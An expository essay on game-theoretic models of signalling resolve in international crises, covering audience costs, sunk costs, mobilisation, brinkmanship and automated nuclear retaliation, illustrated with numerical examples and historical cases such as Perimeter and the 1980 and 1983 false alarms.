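Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared tying hands (creating audience costs) with sinking costs (paying in advance). In this simpler model, a state chooses how strong a signal to send, the target yields or resists, and if it resists, the state fights or backs down.

At the last move, a state fights if it prefers war to retreating and suffering the audience cost, which is the penalty for backing down. A state that intends to fight will never suffer this cost, so it can raise it as high as it likes. It raises the cost until no state that intends to back down would want to copy it. Only real threats remain, so the target resists only if it prefers war to giving way.

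Sunk costs also stop bluffing, but a resolved state has to bear them. Suppose half of all states value the province at 90 and half at 40. Of every ten targets, four would resist even if war were certain. Three yield only if they think the chance of war is above 70%, and three yield if they think it is above 20%.

If audience costs of 20 are possible, both resolved and unresolved states bind themselves, and 60% of targets yield. On average, the resolved state gets 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70, and the unresolved state gets 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 10 = 20.

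With sunk costs, an unresolved state that passed for resolved would get the province six times in ten and retreat the other four, for an average payoff of 24. The resolved state must therefore spend 24 to make bluffing pointless, which reduces its own payoff to 46, while the unresolved state stays silent and gets 0.

| Means of making the threat | Resolved state gets | Unresolved state gets | Average | Chance of war |
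|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience cost of 20 | 70 | 20 | 45 | 40% |
| Spending 24 in advance | 46 | 0 | 23 | 20% |
| Audience cost of 5 | 55 | 8.5 | 31.75 | 35% |
| Words alone | 55 | 12 | 33.5 | 35% |

A state gains almost twice as much by tying its hands as by sinking costs, but the chance of war also doubles. Four targets in ten resist in either case. War is more likely when hands are tied because unresolved states then make threats too, and have to fight when the target resists. They accept this risk because they gain more from the provinces they win without fighting than they lose in the wars.

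The extra wars disappear if few targets would yield. An unresolved state gains from binding itself only if more than 20% of targets would yield when faced with certain war. Below that, it stays silent, and tying hands leads to no more war than sinking costs. Sawada and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with two types of defender, where audience costs always lead to at least as much war as sunk costs, and sometimes to more.

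Political leaders seem to understand both signals. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, found that each signal made a threatener appear more resolved.

### When the penalty is too small

Fearon's result depends on leaders being able to make retreat worse than war. Slantchev doubts that they can when the penalty for retreating is as vague as lost national honour and the alternative is the death and destruction of war.

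Suppose the largest audience cost a leader can create is 5. An unresolved state would rather lose 5 than lose 10 in a war, so it backs down if the target resists. Targets know that half the threats are bluffs, so only the three in ten with the lowest critical risk give way. Making the threat still gets an unresolved state 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 5 = 8.5 on average, which is better than staying silent.

The chance of war is 35%, compared with 20% under sunk costs, even though unresolved states never fight. Three in ten targets resist because they hope they are facing a bluffer, although they would have yielded to a state they knew was resolved. The small penalty also leaves states worse off than words alone would, because bluffers sometimes incur it and it makes no one's threat more convincing. When resolved states are rarer, a higher penalty can be useful even if it is below 10, because it deters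 some bluffs. Sawada and colleagues propose that a state with limited audience costs should instead commit in advance to a rule for sending costly signals.

Leaders may also be unable to choose what the public punishes. In the autumn of 1990, President George H. W. Bush doubled American forces in Saudi Arabia to put pressure on Iraq. Polls showed that most Americans opposed the increase, and Bush then publicly offered direct talks. Slantchev argues that Saddam Hussein took the offer as evidence that the United States lacked the resolve to fight. In this case, the public penalised escalation and made the threat less credible. Losing a war can also be worse for a leader than retreating, especially in a dictatorship, and the fear of defeat then offsets some of the audience cost.

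### Public pledges as bargaining leverage

If the two sides can divide the province, instead of one side taking all of it, a public pledge can also improve a leader's terms by raising the minimum the leader can accept.

Suppose two states have an even chance of winning a war over territory worth 1, and each would lose 0.2 by fighting. Each then expects 0.3 from war and would accept any larger share of the territory instead. One leader then promises the public at least 0.6 and would suffer a loss of 0.4 for accepting less. Half the territory would now be worth 0.1 to this leader, compared with 0.3 from war. The other state would still rather keep 0.4 than fight, so it has to offer 0.6.

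If both leaders promise their publics 0.6, however, the pledges add up to 1.2, which leaves no bargaining range. The states then fight, although each would have accepted half before the pledges. A leader who sees the other's pledge in time can avoid war by asking for less, so each has a reason to commit first.

Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, showed that this leverage makes pledges much less useful as signals. Suppose that state A wants more territory, and state B makes it one offer. Each has an even chance of winning a war. War would cost B 0.2, and would cost A 0.1 if A is resolved and 0.3 if it is not. A therefore needs a share of at least 0.4 to stay at peace if it is resolved, and 0.2 if it is not. B would give up at most 0.7 to avoid war. If B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is resolved, it offers 0.2, which is worth 0.65 to B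 on average, because offering 0.4 would guarantee peace but leave B with only 0.6. A rejects the offer and fights if it is resolved, so the chance of war is 30%.

If A is resolved, it might try to show this by pledging to get 0.6. But an unresolved A would make the same pledge, because it too would get a larger offer. The only pledge an unresolved A would not copy is one above 0.7, which B would refuse, so a resolved state can prove its resolve only by making war certain.

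A moderate pledge can still prevent war, even if B learns nothing from it about A's resolve. Suppose A makes the same pledge, to get at least 0.35, whether or not it is resolved. B can no longer satisfy an unresolved A with 0.2. Offering 0.35 would be worth 0.545 to B on average, because a resolved A would still fight, while offering 0.4 would leave B with 0.6 for certain. B therefore offers 0.4, and there is no war.

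These results weaken the argument that audience costs keep democracies at peace by revealing their intentions. Tarar and Leventoğlu conclude that if democratic leaders find it easier to make binding pledges, they may be better at extracting concessions but no better at showing their resolve.

### Threats that depend on an alliance's vote

An alliance may need its members to agree before it can carry out a threat to retaliate. NATO, for example, decides shared policies by consensus, although the United States keeps control of its own nuclear weapons in Europe. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models a coalition that jointly controls its weapons and announces in advance how many votes it needs to use them.

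In the model, an adversary gains *B* if its attack goes unanswered and loses *C* if the coalition retaliates. It attacks if the probability of retaliation is below a threshold called its critical risk, *B* / (*B* + *C*). Requiring fewer votes makes retaliation more likely after a real attack, but also after a false alarm. Suppose a coalition has four members, each of which votes to retaliate 90% of the time after a real attack and 20% of the time after a false alarm.

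| Votes needed | Retaliation after a real attack | Retaliation after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 18% |
| 3 | 95% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 66% | 0.2% |

An adversary that would gain three times as much from an unanswered attack as it would lose from retaliation has a critical risk of 75%. A four-member coalition deters it if retaliation requires three votes, but not if it requires all four. In simulations of four-member coalitions, Aambø found that a majority rule usually gave the best balance between credibility and the risk of accidental retaliation, while giving one country sole control performed worst.

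The calculation assumes that members vote independently. But allies share intelligence, so one false alarm could mislead all of them, and a majority rule would give less protection than the table shows. Voting can also make a reluctant alliance's threat less credible than a single member's. If each member had only a 40% chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack, the chance of getting three votes would be 18%.

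## The case for paying before the fight

Some governments cannot make retreat painful enough to commit themselves, and others do not want to risk trapping themselves in a war. Both can still try to show resolve by spending money before the target decides, which leaves them as free as before to fight or back down.

### What a signal has to cost

Consider again the state that can win a province by fighting at a cost of 50, and that values the province at 90 if it is resolved and 40 if it is not. Suppose every target would give way if it were sure the state would fight. An unresolved state would spend up to 40 to pass for a resolved one, because the province is worth 40 to it. A resolved state must therefore spend 40 before the target will believe it. It then gets the province without fighting and is left with 50, compared with 40 if it had fought.

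The signal works because a resolved state gains more than an unresolved one when the target gives way. The resolved state would otherwise have fought, so it saves the 50 that war would have cost. An unresolved state would otherwise have backed down, so it gains only the province, worth 40. The difference does not depend on these exact numbers, because an unresolved state by definition values the province at less than the cost of winning it. When only 60% of targets would yield, as in the comparison with audience costs, the cost of a convincing signal falls to 24.

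Spending more than necessary achieves nothing. Slantchev points out that the target needs to know only whether the state will fight, not exactly how much it values the province. In the standard model, all resolved states therefore send the same signal, however much they care.

Pure examples are hard to find. One candidate is the American nuclear missiles in Western Europe during the Cold War. Once each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the other, these missiles could hardly affect the outcome of an all-out war, yet the United States kept paying for them. But Slantchev is unsure whether they were meant more to impress the Soviet Union or to reassure American allies. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviewed the examples scholars usually give and found almost no clear-cut cases.

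Targets may also not respond as the theory predicts. Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016) reports experiments in which people with high resolve sank costs more often, but their opponents did not yield as the people sinking costs expected. The political scientist Noam Reich has proposed a rival theory, dynamic screening, in which resolved states don't use sunk costs or audience costs. On this account, if a crisis lasts long enough, each side concludes that the other will never end it, and a state that invests in diplomacy looks hesitant.

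### When the spending also buys strength

In a crisis, governments spend mostly on their armed forces, and this spending makes them more likely to win a war. Slantchev (2005) argued in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilisation therefore both sinks costs and ties hands, and that models with only one of these effects give misleading results.

Suppose a state values the province at 90 but has only an even chance of winning a war that costs 50. Fighting is worth 45 − 50 = −5, so its threat to fight is not credible. It then spends 30 on mobilising, which raises its chance of winning to 80%. Fighting is now worth 72 − 50 = 22 more than retreating, because the state has already spent the 30. It will therefore fight if the target resists, even though mobilising and then fighting is worth 72 − 80 = −8 overall, which is worse than doing nothing. If the target yields, the state gains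 90 − 30 = 60.

Mobilising can thus make a state willing to fight when it otherwise would not be, which burning money cannot do. It also lowers the target's chance of winning from 50% to 20%, which gives the target more reason to yield. An audience cost does not change the target's chance of winning.

In Slantchev's model, a defender holds territory that it values at 0.6 and decides how much to spend on its forces. A challenger, which could value the territory at anything from 0 to 1, then either gives up or mobilises its own forces. The side that spends more is more likely to win, and war costs the defender a further 0.2.

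If war would cost the challenger 0.35, the defender spends only 0.07. A challenger that values the territory at less than 0.33 leaves it alone. Any other challenger mobilises, spending 0.33, and the defender concedes. There is no war, but the defender has a 67% chance of losing the territory. About 13% of the challengers that mobilise are bluffing. The defender concedes anyway, because the other 87% would fight and their preparations have made war much worse for the defender.

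If war would cost the challenger only 0.01, the defender spends 0.25, and the result depends on how much the challenger wants the territory.

| Challenger's value for the territory | What the challenger does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.36 | Does not mobilise | Defender keeps the territory |
| 0.36 to 0.55 | Mobilises enough to fight | War |
| Above 0.55 | Spends 0.50 | Defender concedes |

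The chance of war is 19% at the start and rises to 30% once the challenger mobilises. A challenger that values the territory at 0.5 could make the defender concede, but only by spending as much as the territory is worth. It does better to spend about 0.10 and fight, even though it would win only 29% of the time. The defender could have deterred this challenger by spending 0.37, but it did not know which challenger it faced, and spending that much was not worthwhile on average.

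By the time these two sides fight, both threats are credible and both sides know it. They fight because neither has made war bad enough for the other. A credible threat therefore does not always prevent war, and preventing a war can take more arms than fighting one. The challengers that value the territory most get it without war, while those that value it moderately have to fight. This differs from Banks's result that the side with private information runs a greater risk of war the more it expects to gain from fighting, which assumes that the sides cannot change their strength during the crisis.

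Slantchev's later book, *Military Threats*, used simulations to compare mobilisation with other ways of making a threat. Mobilising usually made war least likely because it made the challenger less willing to fight. In one simulated crisis with high stakes for both sides and a military balance of 55% in the defender's favour, the chance of war was zero with mobilisation and 100% with every other kind of threat. But when the balance strongly favoured the challenger, mobilising could make war more likely than burning money did. The simulations also favour the defender because the challenger cannot build up its own forces in reply.

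### Four kinds of cost

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) classifies signals by when the state incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the state does later. Sinking costs and tying hands are only two of the four possible combinations.

| | Cost is the same whatever the state does | Cost depends on what the state does |
|---|---|---|
| State pays now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
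| State pays later | Instalment costs | Tied hands |

Instalment costs are fixed costs that fall due in the future. If the United States builds a nuclear base on an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. Quek estimates that a NATO nuclear base costs about $260 million a year to maintain. The target has to judge whether the payments will continue, so instalments can create a commitment problem of their own. Instalments are most convincing when closing the base would cost more than keeping it.

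A state pays reducible costs now but can partly recover them by carrying out its threat. Bomb shelters, for example, are expensive to build but make a war less damaging. Suppose shelters reduce the cost of winning the province from 50 to 30. An unresolved state that values the province at 40 would then gain 10 by fighting, so it would no longer back down. Mobilisation seems to work similarly, since a state recovers some of the cost of a stronger army only in a war, though Quek treats it as a mixture of sinking costs and tying hands. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal made a threat more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low.

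### Signalling restraint

A state may also want to signal that it will not use its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies Quek's four costs to a possible future in which the United States is the first country to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Other governments might fear that such AI would give the United States a decisive advantage, which it could use to threaten their survival, and they might attack first to prevent this. Patell and Guest are not certain that such an advantage is possible, but fear of it could be enough to cause a war.

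Sunk costs cannot reassure rivals here because an aggressive state would pay more than a restrained one. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 10, and dominating its rivals would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would pay up to 10 to reassure its rivals and avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 60, because it would avoid the war and then dominate them. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore also deter the restrained one. Instalment costs have the same weakness.

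Tying hands could work if the penalty for breaking the promise were more than 50, since even an aggressive government would then keep it. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might have little power to punish a state that already dominated them.

Patell and Guest think that reducible costs are more promising. The United States could place assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. If it got them back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then, so they suggest keeping AI chips in a country the United States has little control over. American companies could still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them. The sum at stake would have to be enormous, however, because powerful AI might make today's fortunes look trivial. An aggressive government might also take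 the assets back by force.

Rivals also learn little about a restrained government's successor from the signals that government sends today. But partial reassurance can be enough to prevent a war. If a rival would lose 10 from a preventive war and 100 from being dominated, it would attack only if it thought the chance of domination was above 10%. Measures that lowered its estimate from 12% to 8% would prevent the war.

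### Committing to a signalling rule

Ordinary sunk costs have to be large enough to deter imitation. Sawada and colleagues propose that a state give up the ability to imitate. Before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute, it publicly commits to a rule that links its later resolve to visible acts. When the dispute arises, the state learns its resolve and carries out the act the rule prescribes. It can still choose whether to fight.

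In one numerical example, a resolved defender values what it holds at 3, and an unresolved one values it at 0.8. Either would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting reduces its payoff by 1.5 whether it wins or loses, so war is worth 0.3 to the resolved defender and −1.02 to the unresolved one. If challengers were sure the defender would fight, two-thirds would stay away and the rest would attack. All would attack a defender they knew to be unresolved.

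Without a rule, an unresolved defender would spend up to ⅔ × 0.8 = 0.53 to pass for a resolved one, so a resolved defender has to spend that much. With a rule, an unresolved defender cannot imitate a resolved one, so the resolved defender only needs to spend enough for a challenger to distinguish its act from doing nothing, which is 0.1 in the example.

The rule can also be reversed, so that doing nothing shows resolve and spending money shows a lack of it. Suppose the defender has a 90% chance of being resolved. Making resolved defenders spend 0.1 costs 0.09 on average. Making unresolved defenders spend 0.1 instead costs only 0.01 on average, and challengers learn just as much. A defender that knew it was unresolved would never choose to pay to reveal its weakness, but it can accept the rule before it knows, because it probably won't have to pay. The reversed rule is cheaper whenever the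 defender is more likely than not to be resolved.

The next table applies the model to a defender with an even chance of being resolved.

| How the defender signals | Defender's average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Spending without a rule | 0.78 | 17% |
| Spending under a rule | 1.00 | 17% |
| Audience cost of at most 0.6 | 0.73 | 29% |
| Audience cost of 1.02 or more | 1.15 | 33% |

The rule lowers the cost of the information but does not change the information itself, so the chance of war stays the same. War occurs only when a resolved defender meets a challenger that would attack anyway.

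An audience cost of 0.6 is too small to stop bluffing. About 22% of unresolved defenders bluff, and because challengers know this, 57% of challengers attack a defender that has sent the signal, instead of 33%. More challengers therefore end up at war with a resolved defender. Sawada and colleagues prove that a signalling rule always gives the defender a higher average payoff and a lower chance of war when audience costs are too small to stop bluffing or to commit an unresolved state to fight.

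Large audience costs still give the defender a higher payoff. When they are 1.02 or higher, an unresolved defender would rather fight than retreat, so two-thirds of challengers don't attack either type of defender, and the defender spends nothing. But every attack now leads to war.

Sometimes a smaller audience cost can stop bluffing without causing these extra wars. If only 40% of challengers would stay away from a defender that was sure to fight, a penalty of 0.53 would be enough. A resolved defender could stop bluffing by burning only 0.32. The audience cost has to be larger because a bluffer incurs it only when a challenger attacks, which happens 60% of the time. But nobody actually incurs it, and the chance of war is the same as with burned money.

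The case for complete separation depends on the model's assumption that the defender's payoff rises faster and faster as challengers become more certain of its resolve. This is not true in the province example, where some targets resist whatever they believe and the others give in once they are a little over 70% sure of the state's resolve. In that example, letting 40% of unresolved states send the signal would persuade just as many targets as letting none of them send it.

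Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws could provide the necessary commitment. The American DEFCON system already links levels of threat to planned military measures. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Soviet Union would notice any reduction in readiness, but he also wanted the bomber force to stand down soon because the alert was using up spare parts. Officials understood that an alert used up resources and sent a signal. But they could still decide when to change it, and a signalling rule would have to remove that discretion.

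An algorithm could instead assess the state's resolve and carry out the prescribed act, for example by firing ammunition where it would hurt no one. But a government would still be tempted to interfere. In the example with the 0.1 signal, an unresolved defender that broke the rule and passed for resolved would gain 0.43 on average. Sawada and colleagues leave open how well the method works if a government can sometimes change the plan or override the algorithm. Measuring resolve is also difficult, because if the system relied on leaders to report how much they cared, they would have the same reason to exaggerate as before.

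## The case for shared risk and automatic retaliation

Few people would believe a government that threatened to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute. But it could take steps that make an accidental nuclear war more likely, and refuse to reverse them until it got its way. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he compared the brink of war to a curved slope on which a person can stand but might slip. If a rope joins two climbers on the slope, one can frighten the other by moving further down, without threatening to jump. In a crisis, the slip could be a misread radar signal, an officer who exceeds orders or a small battle that spreads.

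### Running a risk instead of promising a punishment

In the punishment example, the target's critical risk was 20%. Suppose the threatener can make refusal carry a 25% chance of the punishment, without anyone having to choose it. Refusing is then worth 100 − 200 × 0.25 = 50 to the target. Complying is worth 60, so the target complies.

If the target holds out, the threatener loses 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 on average, whereas it would have lost 50 if it had bound itself to punish. The risky threat is therefore worth making if the target has at least a 24% chance of complying, compared with 56% for the certain threat.

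The threatener still has to be willing to start the risk. After a refusal, a 25% chance of losing 50 is worse than backing down, so the target may doubt that the threatener will go ahead. Brinkmanship reduces this problem by dividing the risk into small steps and giving the target time to concede during each one. If the target does not concede, a step with a 5% chance of disaster gives the threatener an expected loss of 2.5. A concession is worth 40, so the step is worth taking if the chance that the target will concede before disaster strikes is more than about 6%.

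The danger must also fall sharply when the target complies. Suppose the forces on alert take time to stand down, so a 10% chance of disaster remains after the target gives in. Complying is then worth 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 100 = 44, and the target does better by refusing and facing the 25% risk.

### A contest of nerve

The target can usually raise the risk too, so the crisis becomes a contest over who will tolerate the risk longer. Barry Nalebuff modelled such a contest in 1986, and Powell studied nuclear brinkmanship in 1988 using a model in which each side has private information. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) uses a similar model to examine how the outcome changes when each side better understands what it stands to gain.

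In their model, two sides move up a scale of escalation until one concedes or disaster strikes. Neither knows where on the scale the disaster will happen. The side that concedes gets 1, its rival gets 1 + *v*, where *v* is the rival's benefit from winning, and a disaster leaves both with 0. Each side knows its own *v* but only how likely each value is for its rival. A side's critical risk is *v* / (1 + *v*), so the target in the punishment example, with a critical risk of 20%, would have a *v* of 0.25.

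At each moment, a side weighs the chance that its rival is about to concede, which would bring it an extra *v*, against the chance that disaster is about to strike, which would destroy the 1 it could still get by conceding. It holds on as long as the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. If *v* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a side plans to run a total risk of 1 − (1 − *v*)*e*^*v* before it concedes.

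| Benefit of winning (*v*) | Critical risk | Total risk the side plans to run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 17% | 2% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 18% |
| 0.80 | 44% | 55% |
| 0.95 | 49% | 87% |

The most determined sides plan to run more risk than they would accept in a single gamble, because most rivals give way long before the risk gets that high. The side with less to gain always concedes first, and the contest ends in disaster 13% of the time.

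Making each step of escalation more dangerous does not change the total risk the two sides run, because both respond by conceding at an earlier step. Nalebuff found a similar result for the damage that brinkmanship causes. Sorokin and Winter conclude that hotlines, buffer zones and tighter control over launch authority may not make peace more likely if they only slow the growth of the risk, though they may help in other ways. The result requires both sides to know how fast the risk is growing. Leaders who underestimated it would wait too long to concede.

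Higher stakes make disaster more likely. If larger values of *v* become more common, raising the average from 1/2 to 2/3, the chance of disaster increases from 13% to 19%. Both sides are then worse off on average, even though the prize is worth more to them.

Better information has the opposite effect. Suppose the benefit of winning could be anything from 0 to 10. If each side knows only the average, 5, the contest ends peacefully 29% of the time. If each knows its own benefit exactly, it ends peacefully 53% of the time. A side that learns it has little to gain concedes early, which is enough to end the crisis. Learning that it has a lot to gain makes a side hold on longer, but this matters only if its rival holds on too.

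Fearon's account of war concerned what each side knows about the other. Here, peace becomes more likely because each side understands its own interests better, though neither learns anything about its rival. The result assumes that one side's benefit is unrelated to the other's. That would not be true if, for example, both were unsure how much oil lay under a disputed seabed.

Informing only one side is less reliable than informing both. If the two sides are equally well informed at the start, a small improvement in one side's information helps half as much as the same improvement for both. But if one side starts out better informed, improving only one side's information can make disaster more likely. In one example with benefits between 0 and 1, one side knows its benefit exactly and the other knows little more than the average. The poorly informed side gives way almost at once against most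 opponents, so peace is nearly certain. If both sides knew their benefits exactly, the chance of peace would fall to 87%.

### Perimeter

In brinkmanship, a leader can still stop before the disaster. A doomsday machine would remove that choice, the threatener's last move in the crisis game, by retaliating automatically when certain conditions were met. The name comes from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds such a machine but has not yet told anyone about it when an American bomber attacks.

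The nearest real example is a Soviet system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993) described it as almost fully automatic. Once the general staff had activated it, a radio station near Moscow would monitor for nuclear explosions and for a break in communications with the staff. After a small team carried out some mechanical procedures, special rockets would automatically fly over the missile fields and transmit launch orders directly to the missiles. In a test on 13 November 1984, one of these rockets took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia and relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka.

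The rockets were real, but later research indicates that people had a larger part in the decision. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet missiles could not physically carry out a launch order in peacetime. The country's leaders first had to send a preliminary command, which connected the launch system and authorized a reserve command post to order a strike, but only after the post confirmed that nuclear weapons had exploded and that both the leadership and the main command post of the general staff were gone.

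In most accounts, Perimeter then passed the decision to officers in a protected bunker. According to a *Wired* passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Russia's Doomsday Machine Still Activated*, the system would shut down if the line to the general staff still worked and no further signs of attack appeared for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour. Podvig writes that outsiders don't know how much freedom the officers had.

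Soviet officials considered a fully automatic system for retaliation. Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) describes a 1985 document in which Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party department for military industry, complained that a proposal for such a system had received too little attention. Leaders would have switched it on during a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". The proposal did not win enough support, and the Soviet system never operated this way.

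Perimeter is weak evidence that automation makes threats credible. It addressed the danger that an American attack would kill everyone who could order a response, which concerns the ability to retaliate rather than the will. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it could not have frightened an adversary that did not know about it.

There was also some reason to doubt the will to retaliate. At a 1972 exercise, Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens. A general who was there recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, "trembled" when asked to press a button and wanted to be sure that it was only an exercise. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) includes his account. Leaders could delegate the decision to an officer in a bunker,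 but the officer might hesitate too. A doomsday machine would remove the human decision altogether.

The United States relied on delegation too. Blair reported that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

### Do automated threats frighten people more?

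No government has openly made an automated nuclear threat, so there is no historical record of how targets respond. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) instead used survey experiments in *Delegating Destruction*. They expected automation to make a threat more believable because the harm from a nuclear war does not affect whether a computer launches unless its programmers account for it.

The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Some respondents read that Putin would decide whether to launch. Others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American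 intelligence had confirmed the order, and the second group also read that the automated system was on.

Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line and said whether they would support crossing it.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 UK adults | About 1,060 UK adults | 117 members of the UK Parliament |
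| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both cases |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

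In Study 1, 20% of respondents strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. But between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it, so automation was far from enough to make the British public back down. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make people feel more threatened by Russia and more supportive of military spending and nuclear weapons, but it had no significant effect on these attitudes, perhaps because Russia's invasion and nuclear threat had already alarmed people in both groups.

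In Study 1, the second group was told that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Study 2 left this out because a leader might be able to override a real system. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Study 3 used the wording of Study 2 but showed each member of Parliament both versions, in random order. This makes a small sample more informative but the purpose of the comparison easier to guess. Members were less willing to cross the red line when the threat was automated, but did not think nuclear use any more likely. This fits poorly with the theory that automation works by making the threat more credible.

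Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The members may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated system and so more worried about the worst outcome. This explanation requires them to dislike uncertainty for its own sake, because the estimate was 39% in both cases and a target that compared only average payoffs would have responded to both threats in the same way. Or the members may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to the public. Automation would then help the threatener by giving the target's leaders an excuse, even if it did not make them more afraid.

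The public's fear of accidents further complicates the results. In Study 1, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, but it raised the perceived chance of accidental use by slightly more even if NATO held back. A target that compared only these two dangers would have hardly any more reason to give way than before, just as the target in the punishment example refused when compliance still left a 10% risk. The respondents may have assumed Russia would switch the system off once NATO backed down, or they may have reacted to the overall danger.

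### False alarms

An automatic system can fire when the target has done nothing. Suppose the threatener in the punishment example builds a machine that always makes the target comply but has a probability *f* of firing in error. The machine's expected value is 40 × (1 − *f*) − 50*f*, which is positive as long as *f* is below 44%. A nuclear war would be far worse than a loss of 50. If the loss were 5,000, the expected value would be positive only if *f* were below 0.8%.

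Early-warning systems have produced many false signals. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs one of the best-documented cases. At 2.25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the headquarters of the American bomber force showed two missiles approaching from submarines, and 18 seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes, the duty officer had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which ran the warning system, replied that its sensors had detected nothing. But new missiles kept appearing on the displays, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes.

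The cause was a faulty 47-cent computer chip that inserted the digit 2 into messages that should have reported no missiles. The error recurred three days later, and the bomber crews started their engines again, although everyone already knew the system was producing false messages.

NORAD told Senate investigators that computers or communications equipment produced false information two or three times a year. A machine that fired every time this happened would have had nearly a one in five chance of firing by mistake during a month-long crisis. A careful designer would lower this risk by requiring confirmation from other sensors.

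The best confirmation of an attack is a nuclear explosion, and Perimeter's operators had to wait for one. But an automated system meant to keep NATO out of Estonia could not require one, because it would have to respond to conventional missiles and aircraft. The system in the survey scenario launched on early-warning data alone. An automated system is therefore more vulnerable to false alarms when a state uses it to protect a conquest than when its purpose is to guarantee retaliation after a nuclear attack.

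The system would also have to distinguish an intervention from an exercise or a routine patrol. Schwartz and Horowitz note that if it relied on machine learning, its designers would have almost no real data on nuclear war to train it on, and its errors would be harder to predict than those of a system with fixed rules. A later section describes the further problems that language models add.

### How much protection a human decision gives

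People have caught some false alarms. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported several missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because a real American attack would have involved far more missiles and partly because the system was new and unreliable. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the mistake.

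Researchers disagree about how close the 1983 alarm came to causing a war. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. Podvig considers this extremely unlikely, because even if Soviet leaders had believed the alarm, they would probably have done no more than send the preliminary command and wait for explosions. Podvig's view is more convincing because it takes into account what Soviet procedures required after an alarm. It also suggests that the decision to wait for an attack to land gave more protection than any one officer's judgement.

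The American case shows how little a human decision can add when the procedures are poor. The officers on duty in June 1980 could see satellite and radar data showing no attack, yet they kept following their checklists. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* argues that a sophisticated AI system's assessment might be even harder to dismiss than a row of numbers, especially if nobody knew how the system had reached it.

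False alarms do not make automated threats less frightening, and may make them more so. But they give a government a strong reason not to build an automatic retaliation system, so the target has reason to doubt that one exists.

### Proving that the machine is on

A target does not need to be certain that the machine is on to give in. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the threatener's leaders would punish a refusal themselves, and the target's critical risk is 20%. A machine that would certainly punish a refusal if it were on raises the total risk above 20% if the target thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that it is on.

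But a government could bluff without risking an accident by making the same announcement and not switching anything on. The target therefore has reason to ignore the announcement, just as A ignored B's claims about its costs in the bargaining model.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge this incentive to bluff in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. A government could not easily prove its claim by sharing the computer code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. The government could instead test the system in public, or its leaders could stake their reputations on the claim. The target might also learn the truth from spies or intercepted messages. The claim would be easier to believe from a ruler who was losing a war or distrusted his own generals.

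Even proof that the machine is on may not make the threat credible, because the target also has to believe that nobody will switch it off. If the threatener's leaders can override the machine after a refusal, they still have to choose whether to carry out the threat, and would rather back down. Removing the override would make the threat more credible, but it would also remove the last chance to stop the machine from retaliating after a false alarm.

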